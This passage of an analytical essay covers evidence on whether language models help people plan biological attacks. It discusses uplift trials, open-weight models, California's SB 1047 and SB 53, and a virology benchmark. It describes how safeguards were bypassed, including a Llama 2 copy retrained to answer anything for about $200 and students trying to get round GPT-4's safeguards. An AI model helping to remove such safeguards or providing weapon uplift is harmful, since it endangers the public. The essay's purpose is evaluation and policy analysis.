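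Gryphon's specialists wrote five tasks, one for each stage of making and using a biological weapon. Each task involved a different organism, so that nobody would learn the whole process for any one weapon. Participants worked alone for up to five hours, and most finished in about three. Graders scored the answers out of ten for accuracy, completeness and innovation, without knowing which came from participants with GPT-4. OpenAI also measured how long participants took and asked them how hard they found each task.

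With GPT-4, average accuracy rose by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, and completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41. OpenAI suspected that completeness rose partly because chatbots write long answers, while people searching the web do not write down every useful detail they find. The other three measures showed no clear change. None of the differences was significant by the standard OpenAI applied, and it concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift".

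OpenAI was also surprised by how much dangerous information was already online. It thought a lack of laboratory access and expertise was more likely to hold attackers back, much as Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had argued.

Meta reported a similar result that July in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Teams of two spent six hours planning a fictitious biological or chemical attack, some with only the internet and some with Llama 3 as well. Meta had equipped the model with web search, tools for running code and a library of hundreds of relevant papers, but found no significant uplift.

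### How a small trial can miss a real effect

A significance test calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one researchers observed. By convention, they call the difference significant if that figure is below 5%. If it is higher, the difference could plausibly be due to chance or to a real effect that the experiment was too small to confirm. The biologist Lewis Halsey (2025) writes in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* that the conventional test can only count against the assumption of no effect, never in favour of it. Yet according to *Why and how we should join the shift from significance testing*, around half of published papers across several fields wrongly treat a non-significant result as evidence of no effect.

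Suppose that a chatbot really raises people's average score from 5 to 6 out of 10. About two-thirds of people score within two points of their group's average. Researchers test 25 people with the chatbot and 25 without.

With groups this small, the result depends partly on who happens to be assigned to which group. If the researchers repeated the experiment many times, the gap between the two averages would typically land about 0.6 points above or below its true value of 1. The gap has to exceed about 1.14 points to count as significant, so the experiment would detect the chatbot's help only about 40% of the time. The other 60% of the time, it would find "no significant difference" even though the help was real. The runs that did detect the help would overstate it, because a gap of 1 point is too small to count as significant.

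The power of an experiment is its chance of detecting a real effect. *Evidence against vs. in favour of a null hypothesis* recommends a power of around 80% for research in psychology and education. To reach that in this example, the researchers would need about 64 people in each group.

Both trials were too small to detect modest effects, as their researchers acknowledged. Mouton and colleagues could detect differences of about one point, and estimated that confirming a difference of 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large. Their published figures imply a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) from 1.2 points worse with a language model to 0.8 points better. This is useful evidence against a large benefit, but it does not rule out a modest one. OpenAI said that its trial could detect only very large effects.

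Researchers who want to show that a model is safe can use an equivalence test instead. They decide in advance the largest effect that would be harmless, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends this method and samples large enough to give 95% power. The limit is hard to choose. Nobody knew in 2024 whether an extra half-point on a poor plan would make an attack any more likely, and OpenAI said more research was needed before anyone could set a limit.

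Some developers still draw too much from small trials. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares ten novices using a new model, Beam, with ten using an existing one, Kimi K3. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero. The developers acknowledged that the sample was small and the result not statistically significant, yet concluded that neither model offered novices material help with biological weapons. The low scores are mildly reassuring, but ten people per group are far too few to rule out help that matters for one user in 20.

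### The dispute over OpenAI's correction

OpenAI's statistical method made a significant result even less likely. Researchers who make 20 comparisons at the 5% level will get one false alarm on average if nothing they test has any effect. To guard against this, many use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. OpenAI had five measures, five tasks and two kinds of participant, which makes 50 comparisons. If it corrected for all of them, a difference counted as significant only at the 0.1% level. In the example with 25 people per group, that would cut the chance of detecting the chatbot's help from 40% to about 5%.

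OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been statistically significant if it had tested nothing else. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of AI companies, argued that correcting for multiple comparisons suits fishing expeditions, in which scientists test many things without a clear idea of what they are looking for. OpenAI, he argued, had one obvious question, whether the model made people more accurate. Marcus thought the company had probably made an honest mistake, but one that hid a result that should worry people.

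His main complaint is persuasive. A single test of total accuracy would have matched the purpose of the trial, and OpenAI itself wrote that missing a real danger may do much more harm than a false alarm. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* makes the same point and advises researchers to publish both corrected and uncorrected results. But a fair single test has to be chosen before anyone sees the data, and OpenAI did not report doing so. A statistically significant result would also have shown only that the 0.88-point gain was probably real, not that it made anyone more dangerous.

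Marcus's other evidence was weaker. The biologists with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which he compared to five coins all coming up tails, a one-in-32 chance. But the same 50 biologists did every task, so a few unusually able people in the GPT-4 group could have raised all five averages. He also noted that four of the 25 biologists with GPT-4 reached a score that OpenAI considered worrying on one task, compared with one of the 25 without it. Even if GPT-4 made no difference, at least four of the five high scorers would be in the GPT-4 group about one time in six.

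Even on Marcus's reading, the benefit went mainly to people with doctorates. He accepted that the non-experts were less of a worry, but the best-known warnings of 2023 had been about people without training. The students may have gained less partly because their version of GPT-4 had safeguards, which some spent time trying to get round.

Gizmodo, as quoted by Semafor, suggested that OpenAI wanted to ease policymakers' fears. Five years earlier, critics had accused the company of the opposite, exaggerating the dangers of GPT-2. Matthew Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, saw no easy solution to the conflict of interest. People will distrust a company that tests its own product, but outside researchers do not automatically get access to unreleased models or to versions without safeguards.

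### What sceptics made of the results

Many readers took the trials as good news. An article headed *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low* told AI developers that the model posed "negligible additional risk", a firmer conclusion than OpenAI's own. A week after the RAND study, Dean Ball cited it in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, to argue against regulating AI models to prevent biological attacks. He wanted governments to control the physical steps instead, by checking orders for synthetic DNA and the customers of automated laboratories. He argued that rules for software that anyone can copy would be unenforceable without something like China's internet firewall. His argument does not depend on RAND's result, because checks on DNA orders would be useful whether or not chatbots help attackers.

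In *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats*, published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think-tank, Martin Makaryan wrote that experts who had warned of "horrifyingly easy" bioterrorism in 2023 had since reversed their position. He cited both trials and a congressional commission on biotechnology, which had also found no significant increase in risk. He argued that banning open-source language models in response to the early alarm would have stifled innovation without dealing with the main biosecurity problems. He preferred biosecurity rules that apply whatever technology an attacker uses.

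Makaryan was right that the trials did not support the most alarming statements of 2023, but he overstated the change of mind. He claimed that RAND had essentially reversed the tone of its initial assessment, but in 2023 RAND had described its interim findings as showing that language models could produce worrying answers, and had left open whether these added anything to what was already online. The final study answered that question for two models. Makaryan also left out the commission's opening qualification, "At this time", when he cited its finding. He quoted Dario Amodei's warning to the Senate as well, but Amodei had been predicting what models would do in two or three years, which a trial of 2023 models could not refute.

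The most thorough sceptical review, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, December 2024), examined two threat models, or accounts of how someone might use AI to cause harm. In one, a language model helps an attacker find information and plan. In the other, a biological design tool helps create a new toxin or pathogen. Several authors worked for Cohere or Mistral, which sell language models and had an interest in light regulation, but others came from universities and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body.

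They found only four studies of planning worth including in a table. The 2023 MIT class had no comparison group. The RAND and OpenAI trials had found no significant effect. Anthropic had reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model, but gave too little detail to judge whether it was significant. Gryphon had taken part in every study except the MIT class, so the evidence came from a narrow group of specialists. No study had tested whether better information made the later, physical stages of an attack more likely to succeed.

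There was even less evidence on biological design tools. Peppin and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had used one to cause harm. They noted that AlphaFold's predicted protein structures worked less well than experimentally measured ones in some drug-design software, and that biological data are expensive to produce and often private. They therefore expected these tools to improve more slowly and less predictably than other AI. They recommended that researchers study every step from idea to attack, and that policymakers focus on models with specialised biological abilities.

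The review concluded that biological harm from AI was "a future risk rather than an immediate threat", and that dismissing it would be irresponsible. This was a reasonable summary of the published evidence. But it also quoted Carl Sagan's rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, which puts the burden of proof on those giving the warning. Marcus and OpenAI both thought that a missed danger could be far worse than a false alarm. On that view, a lack of good evidence is a reason for more testing and perhaps some precautions. Better trials could narrow this disagreement but not end it, because it is partly about how much risk to accept while the evidence is poor.

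### Plans on paper, from the models of 2023

The RAND and OpenAI trials involved no laboratory work, and Walsh thought that both organisations had therefore overstated their conclusions. When RAND published its study, it announced that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state group, though it had tested only whether they improved written plans. Sceptics could reply that practical work is harder than planning, so a good plan would not get an attacker far. But a trial of planning also cannot detect help with practical work, such as advice on why an experiment has failed. Researchers did not test that on a comparable scale until a laboratory trial with 153 novices, published in 2026.

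The scoring could also hide smaller improvements. Walsh pointed out that in OpenAI's trial, someone who missed an early step got no credit for later ones. That is realistic, since a failed step can ruin everything after it, but it means a chatbot could have improved most of an answer without raising its score.

The strongest reply to these trials is that they tested old models. RAND tested models available in the summer of 2023, and OpenAI used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, without web browsing or other tools. Much more capable models have since replaced them, so the results are no guide to what AI can do in 2026. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that a result from GPT-4 may not hold even for its immediate successor, GPT-4o. Mouton and colleagues made no claim about later models, writing that they did not know whether planning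 an attack was just beyond the models' abilities or would always remain out of reach.

OpenAI's assessment soon changed. Peppin and colleagues acknowledged that by December 2024 the company had reported that its newer o1 model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, though OpenAI still thought non-experts would lack the necessary laboratory skills. Fortune (2025) reported that in June 2025 the company expected some of its next models to reach the "high" risk level for biology in its safety rules, partly because they might help people with little scientific training. At the end of that year, two other RAND researchers, Brent and McKelvey (2025), argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that the danger had become real.

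## The dispute over open models and California's bill SB 1047

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, also called weights, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own computers and alter it. The chatbots in the best-known warnings of 2023 mostly ran on their developers' computers. If OpenAI or Anthropic learned that one of these models was giving dangerous answers, the company could train it to refuse or cut off the user, but a developer gives up both options when it publishes a model's weights.

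Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, called releasing a model's weights openly irreversible. A developer can take down its download page, but it cannot delete other people's copies, see what they ask the model, or stop them from training away the refusals. In March 2023 Meta tried to restrict its first LLaMA model to researchers who accepted a licence, but the weights soon leaked. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who questioned Dario Amodei that summer, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about their concerns.

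A mistaken decision to publish a dangerous model could therefore not be reversed. But restricting open models would have drawbacks too. A hospital can run one without sending patients' records to another company, and academics can examine it in ways that the makers of closed models do not allow. Open models also give a handful of companies less control over what AI may do.

### Two copies of Llama 2

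*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) examined what the loss of safeguards might mean for biology. Kevin Esvelt, who had conceived the MIT classroom exercise, was again among the authors. They recruited 17 people around Boston, from complete beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology, and asked them to find out how someone might obtain the 1918 influenza virus as a weapon. The team chose this virus because most people today have some immunity to its descendants, and estimated that a release had about a 95% chance of failing to spread.

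Each participant questioned two copies of Llama 2, Meta's largest open-weight model at the time, one with Meta's safeguards and one that outside developers had trained to answer anything. Participants had to make their pretended motives obvious because Llama 2's safeguards were imperfect. The model might have answered an innocent-sounding question, but it nearly always refused an openly murderous one. By asking only openly murderous questions, the team could imitate a future model with near-perfect safeguards and see what happened when somebody removed them. Eleven of the 17 participants followed the instruction closely.

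The safeguarded copy refused almost everything, and the other copy nearly always tried to help. No participant obtained all the necessary information in the one to three hours available, though one came very close. The model also invented references and facts, which wasted much of the participants' time. The researchers, who could recognise its mistakes, got a complete answer from it in about half an hour.

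The study is most convincing about cost. Gopal and colleagues estimated that an outsider would need $3–6 million in rented computing to train Llama 2, while removing its safeguards had cost about $200. Better safeguards would not protect an open model if anyone could remove them for less than 0.01 per cent of what the model cost to build.

The study provides much less evidence about whether the model made anyone more dangerous. It compared a model that answers with one that refuses, and participants could also search the web. No group had only a search engine, so the experiment could not show how either model compared with one. Gopal and colleagues anticipated this objection and wrote that they did not claim the information was unavailable elsewhere. They argued that people use chatbots for things they could look up because chatbots are easier, and that people are more likely to attempt what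 looks easy. They accepted that the models of the time were arguably not yet too dangerous to publish, but were sure that later ones would be. As makers of open-source software, they said they "profoundly regret these findings".

They wanted liability and mandatory insurance rather than a ban. Developers who published a model's weights, or failed to keep them secure, would be liable for any catastrophe above a set size that the model helped to cause. They would have to carry insurance against this, much as owners of nuclear power plants do. A model with no knowledge of biology would be cheap to insure.

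### "Propaganda or Science"

The most detailed attack on this research came in November 2023 from a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about advanced AI. In *Propaganda or Science*, 1a3orn (2023) checked every source on biological risk cited in a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The policy paper had argued that some future models might be too dangerous to open-source.

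1a3orn set two tests. The substitution principle requires evidence that a language model provides information people cannot easily get elsewhere. The blocker principle requires evidence that the lack of this information is what stops people from making biological weapons. If knowledge were only 0.1% of the difficulty, a perfect tutor could remove only that 0.1%. The second test restates Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument from tacit knowledge as a demand for evidence.

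None of the sources passed. Anthropic had published its conclusions without the data. An overview of the subject called the risks largely speculative and left open whether chatbots were better than search engines. The only experiment was the MIT class, which other policy papers also cited. It had no control group. 1a3orn then turned to the new study by Gopal and colleagues and imagined a world in which web search arrived only in 2020. Researchers there, 1a3orn argued, could have written the same paragraph about search engines, which also make printed knowledge easier to find, and few people would have considered it a good reason to ban them.

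A more specific complaint concerned the paper's second version. The team had given its unguarded model extra training on virology articles, and critics said that any dangerous answers might come from those articles. The revised paper stated that the extra training had made no appreciable difference, but reported no experiment to support this.

Several people who worked in the field replied under the post and conceded a good deal. One of Gopal's co-authors agreed that a search-engine group would have made the study more rigorous, and that without one it could not show that existing open models significantly increased the risk. The co-author still defended the forecast, arguing that a chatbot works as a cheap expert tutor and that a model able to speed up medical research would probably speed up weapons research too. A co-author of the policy paper also accepted the criticism of its biological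 sources.

Other replies to *Propaganda or Science* found mistakes in the critique. The policy paper had said in a footnote that it did not consider existing models too risky, and 1a3orn admitted paying too little attention to its distinction between current and future models. An employee of SecureBio, the non-profit where several of Gopal's team worked, pointed out that biosecurity researchers often hold evidence they think too dangerous to publish. 1a3orn agreed that this was a real difficulty, but thought people who wanted laws passed on secret evidence had to be beyond reproach in what they did publish, and should pay trusted opponents to check their work. This seems right, because even if secrecy was justified, it did not prevent anyone from running a control group.

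### Counting only the added risk

In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues turned the same complaint into a general method for assessing the marginal risk of open models, meaning the risk they add beyond that of closed models or older tools such as web search. They proposed six steps, based on how computer-security specialists analyse threats. They scored the paper by Gopal and colleagues on each step and worked through a cyber example themselves.

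| Step | An untrained person obtains a pandemic virus | An attacker automates the search for software flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Say who would do what, and how | Gopal's team did this clearly | Individual hackers, small groups or states look for vulnerabilities |
| 2. Describe the risk without open models | Missing: no account of how such a person would manage without AI | Attackers already have automated tools, and need only one flaw |
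| 3. Describe existing defences | Partial: immunity and scarce skills, but not controls on buying materials | Companies layer their defences, search their own code and reward people who report flaws |
| 4. Give evidence of added risk | Missing: no comparison with the internet, or with closed models whose safeguards fail | No known case of an attacker succeeding with an open model |
| 5. Ask how easily people could defend against it | Missing: no evidence that liability and insurance would work | Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws |
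| 6. State the assumptions | Missing: no analysis of how future models might change the answer | Defenders keep better access to the best tools, and better models do not upset the balance |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low in the cyber example. They also noted that closed models offered less protection there than people might expect, because a programmer fixing a program and a criminal attacking it may ask the same question. They did not conclude that the marginal risk was low for the biological claim. They found that six of the seven misuse studies they examined were incomplete, but stressed that an incomplete study was not necessarily wrong, only that it did not show on its own that open models had increased the risk. They cited the RAND and OpenAI trials as further reason for doubt, though RAND had not tested any model without safeguards.

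The method makes disagreements easier to locate. Gopal's team and its critics agreed about the first step and disagreed mainly about the fourth. The method also works for other kinds of harm, and its results did not always support openness. When Kapoor's group applied it to fake sexual images of real people, they found a considerable added risk and few good defences.

The method has two weaknesses. First, the answer depends on the starting point. Suppose each new open model lets 10% more people carry out some attack than the model before it. Each release looks tolerable compared with the last, but after ten releases the number of people has grown 2.6-fold. Second, the method requires evidence of added risk, and the clearest evidence may come only after a release that cannot be undone. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their framework could not weigh benefits against risks or deal with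 unforeseen dangers. Their conclusion about hacking depended heavily on the assumptions in the last row, which Anthropic's Mythos cast doubt on in 2026.

### Who had something to gain

Some critics thought the warnings were a way to get rid of competitors. In October 2023 Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the AI research group Google Brain who now invested in AI start-ups, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open source. Within days Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would leave a few companies in control of AI. Both were talking about AI risk in general, but people soon made the same argument about biological weapons.

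Critics also questioned the role of one funder, Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think-tanks. It had given RAND more than $15 million that spring and Georgetown's CSET nearly $100 million since 2019. It had also granted OpenAI $30 million, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the network would push Congress to license advanced AI, which would protect the leading companies and draw attention away from present harms such as bias. 1a3orn wrote that Open Philanthropy had also funded most of the weak biological research, and suspected that it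 had paid for support for a conclusion it already held.

A spokesman for Open Philanthropy denied to Politico that money motivated the organisation or its grantees, and said it also funded people who did not share its concerns. He argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden rich companies and spare small ones. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from Anthropic to charity. He transferred the stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. Republicans in Congress also pursued the matter. In a letter to RAND's chief executive published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), they complained that RAND had played an outsized part in drafting President Biden's order on AI, and that the order protected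 established companies.

The charge of self-interest fits some of those who gave warnings much better than others. Anthropic and OpenAI sold access to closed models and would have gained if governments had restricted open ones. But they disagreed on policy. Sam Altman of OpenAI had urged Congress to license advanced AI, while Jack Clark of Anthropic opposed licensing in June 2023 because it looked like "picking winners". Rocco Casagrande's company was paid to test models, so it had an interest in more testing. Esvelt and his colleagues sold no AI, but they depended on grants from a funder that took the danger seriously.

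Others who gave warnings had little to gain from them, or something to lose. The chemists behind the nerve-agent experiment feared for their industry's reputation, and their co-author Filippa Lentzos, a university researcher, later doubted the warnings about chatbots. Yoshua Bengio, who testified beside Amodei, was a professor in Montreal. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, left a senior job at Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers.

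RAND is the best test of the claim about funding. Open Philanthropy had funded it, and its chief executive was one of the trustees who oversee Anthropic. Three months after the Politico article, RAND published a trial that found no significant help from chatbots, which counts against 1a3orn's accusation that Open Philanthropy funded research "that is always going to give the same result". One commenter also noted that 1a3orn's own best source for the blocker principle came from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, another recipient of Open Philanthropy funding.

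Funders can still shape a field without dictating results. If a grant-maker mostly supports people who are already worried, the field will produce many worried papers and few sceptical ones, even if everyone is honest. That is a reason to check the experiments closely, as 1a3orn did. The sceptics had interests too. LeCun worked for Meta, which gave its models away. Most of Kapoor's 24 co-authors were at universities and non-profits, but some were from Meta, Mozilla AI and Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Whether the MIT class needed a control group does not depend on either side's motives.

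### What SB 1047 would have required

In 2024 the argument moved to the California legislature. State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm". *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) defined this to include the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties. The definition also covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, if a model carries them out or gives precise instructions for them, and similar damage by a model acting with little human oversight.

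The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training one, developers had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan that included tests for dangerous abilities. The bill banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required yearly outside audits from 2026 and allowed the state's attorney general to sue developers.

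Lawmakers wrote the idea of marginal risk into the bill. An early version covered only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The final version instead excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. Courts would have decided how much this excluded. Virology papers are public, but a judge might have doubted whether an ordinary person could find the right one and understand it. Gopal's team and 1a3orn disagreed about the same point.

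Open models caused the most difficulty under SB 1047. The shutdown duty covered only copies that the developer controlled, so Meta would not have had to recall copies that others had downloaded. But developers would have had to account in their tests for what people might do to a model after release, including removing its safeguards. A company that expected its open model to become dangerous after $200 of retraining could hardly have called the risk reasonable. Llama 2 would have been exempt because it cost far less than $100 million to train.

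### The opposition and the veto

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did LeCun, Ng and several Democratic members of Congress from California. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, whose start-up had Andreessen Horowitz's backing, wrote that it would harm universities and open-source developers. Hinton and Bengio supported it. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then decided that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Most of the established companies fought the most prominent bill based on the danger, which is odd if they had invented that danger to win regulation. But they may have preferred another kind of rule, such as a licence, which keeps rivals out without making its holder liable.

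The opponents' strongest point was that the bill's supporters had little evidence of the danger. The published trials had found no significant uplift, and Kapoor's group had found little proof that open models added to the risk. Representative Zoe Lofgren argued that the bill focused on hypothetical dangers and neglected demonstrable ones, and that the science of testing models was too young to base a law on. The opponents had no better evidence for their own predictions that the bill would drive companies away and stifle open source. Some also warned that start-up founders could go to prison. An early draft put developers' safety statements under penalty of perjury, but lawmakers removed this provision in August, and very few start-ups could spend $100 million on training a model.

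Both houses passed the bill at the end of August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, after what *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) called an intense lobbying campaign by the industry. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that size and cost were the wrong test. He argued that small, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so a law about large ones could give people a false sense of security. He also complained that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting, and wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science".

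Newsom wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and expressly rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. His point about small models fits what many scientists feared from biological design tools, but it is an argument for covering more models, and leaving the large ones alone did not address it. His demand for evidence was a stronger argument, because so little had been published by then.

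### The law that followed

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom announced that a group of experts including Li would help to design workable rules. The group's June 2025 report, which had Bommasani as one of its lead writers, recommended that companies be more open about their tests, that whistleblowers be protected and that a system be set up for reporting incidents. It also noted that evidence of AI helping novices with biological and other such weapons had grown. Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* described as an attempt to turn the recommendations into law. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

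Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) called SB 1047 the stricter of the two. The new law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their test results when they release a model, and report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Unlike SB 1047, it does not forbid releasing a dangerous model or require a shutdown switch or a yearly audit. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimated that five to eight companies were large enough to be subject to all the new law's requirements, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

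*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) still covers weapons but narrows the part about hacking. SB 1047 had covered a model that gave a human attacker precise instructions. Under SB 53, a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so an attack in which a criminal directs each step is not covered. SB 53 also changes the exclusion for public information. It now applies to anything available "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model, whether or not an ordinary person could find it. On a strict reading, a chatbot that only explained published papers might not be covered, however much it helped.

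OpenAI and Meta, two of the main opponents of SB 1047, spoke well of its successor, SB 53, when Newsom signed it, though they still preferred a national law. Andreessen Horowitz continued to object to states regulating how companies develop AI, and in August 2025 it joined OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in financing a campaign group against strict state laws. Ng was disappointed when Congress dropped a proposal in July 2025 to stop states from regulating AI. LeCun, who was about to leave Meta, said that November that people who wanted to regulate open models out of existence were scaring the public with dubious studies. Meta had already become more cautious. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that more advanced AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced.

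## The virology test of 2025 and the forecasts it overtook

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked for rules based on empirical evidence. Seven months later, in April 2025, researchers published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a test of practical virology on which the best AI model scored about twice as high as trained virologists. SecureBio, a non-profit that employed several of the Llama 2 study's authors, developed it with the Center for AI Safety and university colleagues.

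### Questions about failed experiments

The VCT is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that researchers use to test different AI models. Its 322 questions are about practical laboratory work, and many include images. Chow's TIME article, *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*, quotes Seth Donoughe of SecureBio describing a typical question. A scientist has been growing a specific virus in specific cells and conditions, something has gone wrong, and the model must work out the most likely cause.

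AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) reports that 57 virologists helped develop the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). They based many of the questions on problems from their own experiments and tried to choose questions that a quick search would not answer. They left out explicitly hazardous material, so the test covers skills that a weapon-maker would share with an ordinary virologist.

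Each question lists several statements, and the person or model answering must mark all the true ones and none of the false ones. Random guessing on a question with five statements would succeed about once in 32 attempts. A score of 20% is therefore much better than chance, although it would be poor on an ordinary multiple-choice test.

About three dozen virologists took parts of the test, answering questions from their own specialities that they had not helped to write or review. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use anything except language models and colleagues, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). The Center for AI Safety's *An Expert Virology Benchmark* gives their average score as 22.1%, against 43.8% for OpenAI's o3 model. The researchers also compared o3 with each virologist on the questions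 in that person's speciality, and o3 did better than 94% of them, or all but two.

Among older models, GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, beat 53% of the experts, and a version of Claude from later that year beat 75%. Public models had probably matched a typical virologist on such questions for months before anyone measured it.

The conditions favoured the models somewhat. A virologist whose experiment has failed would normally ask a colleague and could spend much longer than half an hour on the problem. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) added that some questions were so specialised that they approached the limits of what experts agree on. But the virologists could search the internet, so the test included the comparison that critics had said was missing from the MIT class and the Llama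 2 study.

The test still compared models with experts, whereas the warnings were mostly about novices. Zhang's team, from SecureBio and the company Scale AI, later gave VCT questions to people with no scientific background. These novices averaged 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% when they could also use several language models, slightly better than the experts. Only ten people took part in the written tasks, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is much larger than any in the 2024 trials.

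### How a model can know what nobody wrote down

The VCT challenged the argument from tacit knowledge. Donoughe told TIME that researchers already knew models were good at academic information, but not whether they could help with things that no paper records and that experienced colleagues teach in person. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, said that earlier models had a lot of theoretical knowledge but little practical knowledge, and that this was changing.

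The result shocked some of the test's builders. To explain it, Jasper Götting of SecureBio suggested to Transformer that people call such knowledge tacit because they need years of experience to connect its scattered pieces and hold them all in their heads. He added that a language model can hold far more pieces at once and may not need that experience.

This is good evidence about one of the two kinds of tacit knowledge that Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley distinguished, the kind that somebody could write down. Every question on the VCT has an answer in words, so the test provides little evidence about the other kind, skills that words cannot express. The British physicists, for instance, could not match the Russian results straight away even when they knew the secret of the greased thread.

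Ho and Berg called this second kind "somatic" tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people learn through hands-on practice. They agreed that the VCT and similar tests did not measure it. But they suspected that sceptics overstated its importance, since virologists who discuss the risks of synthetic viruses treat it as one obstacle among several.

Models also did less well on some other tests of practical knowledge. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety report for a product released that July, describes questions about tacit knowledge that OpenAI had written with Gryphon Scientific. People could answer them only if they had tried the procedure themselves or knew the right specialists. All the models scored above 63%, the 80th percentile among experts with doctorates, but none reached the experts' consensus score of 80%. On another test, which asked models to correct faulty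 laboratory procedures in their own words, every model scored below the median of 19 experienced scientists. It was therefore fair to say that models did better than virologists on the VCT, but not that they were better at everything virologists do.

### A threshold expected after 2030

Before the VCT results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, had asked specialists how much such a result would matter. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, generalists with unusually accurate forecasting records. More than half of the experts knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

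Experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. As worded, the question would cover a laboratory accident as well as an attack. They then repeated the estimate under 13 different assumptions about what AI could do. Without those assumptions, the median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year. Assuming that AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT by early 2026, the median expert put it at 1.5%. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

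The respondents were chosen for their knowledge of biology or their skill at forecasting, and the median respondent did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that o3 had reached it by April 2025, at least five years earlier than most respondents had expected. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* adds that models had probably also met a second condition, strong performance on long questions about biological threats.

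The difference between a yearly risk of 0.3% and one of 1.5% grows over a decade. If the yearly risk stays the same and each year is independent of the others, the chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years is 1 − 0.997¹⁰, or about 3%, at the lower rate and 1 − 0.985¹⁰, or about 14%, at the higher rate. The survey covered only 2028, so the ten-year figures depend on those two assumptions.

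The fivefold increase in risk was the respondents' estimate for a world in which AI passed the test years earlier than they expected. They may have assumed that AI in such a world would also have many other surprising abilities, so their estimate does not establish that the risk had already risen fivefold. Someone who learns that o3 has passed the test can conclude that the danger is greater, or that the test was easier for a machine than it looked and therefore means less. We cannot tell from the survey which conclusion its respondents would have drawn. In a 2026 study of forecasts about laboratory work, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates after seeing how novices had performed.

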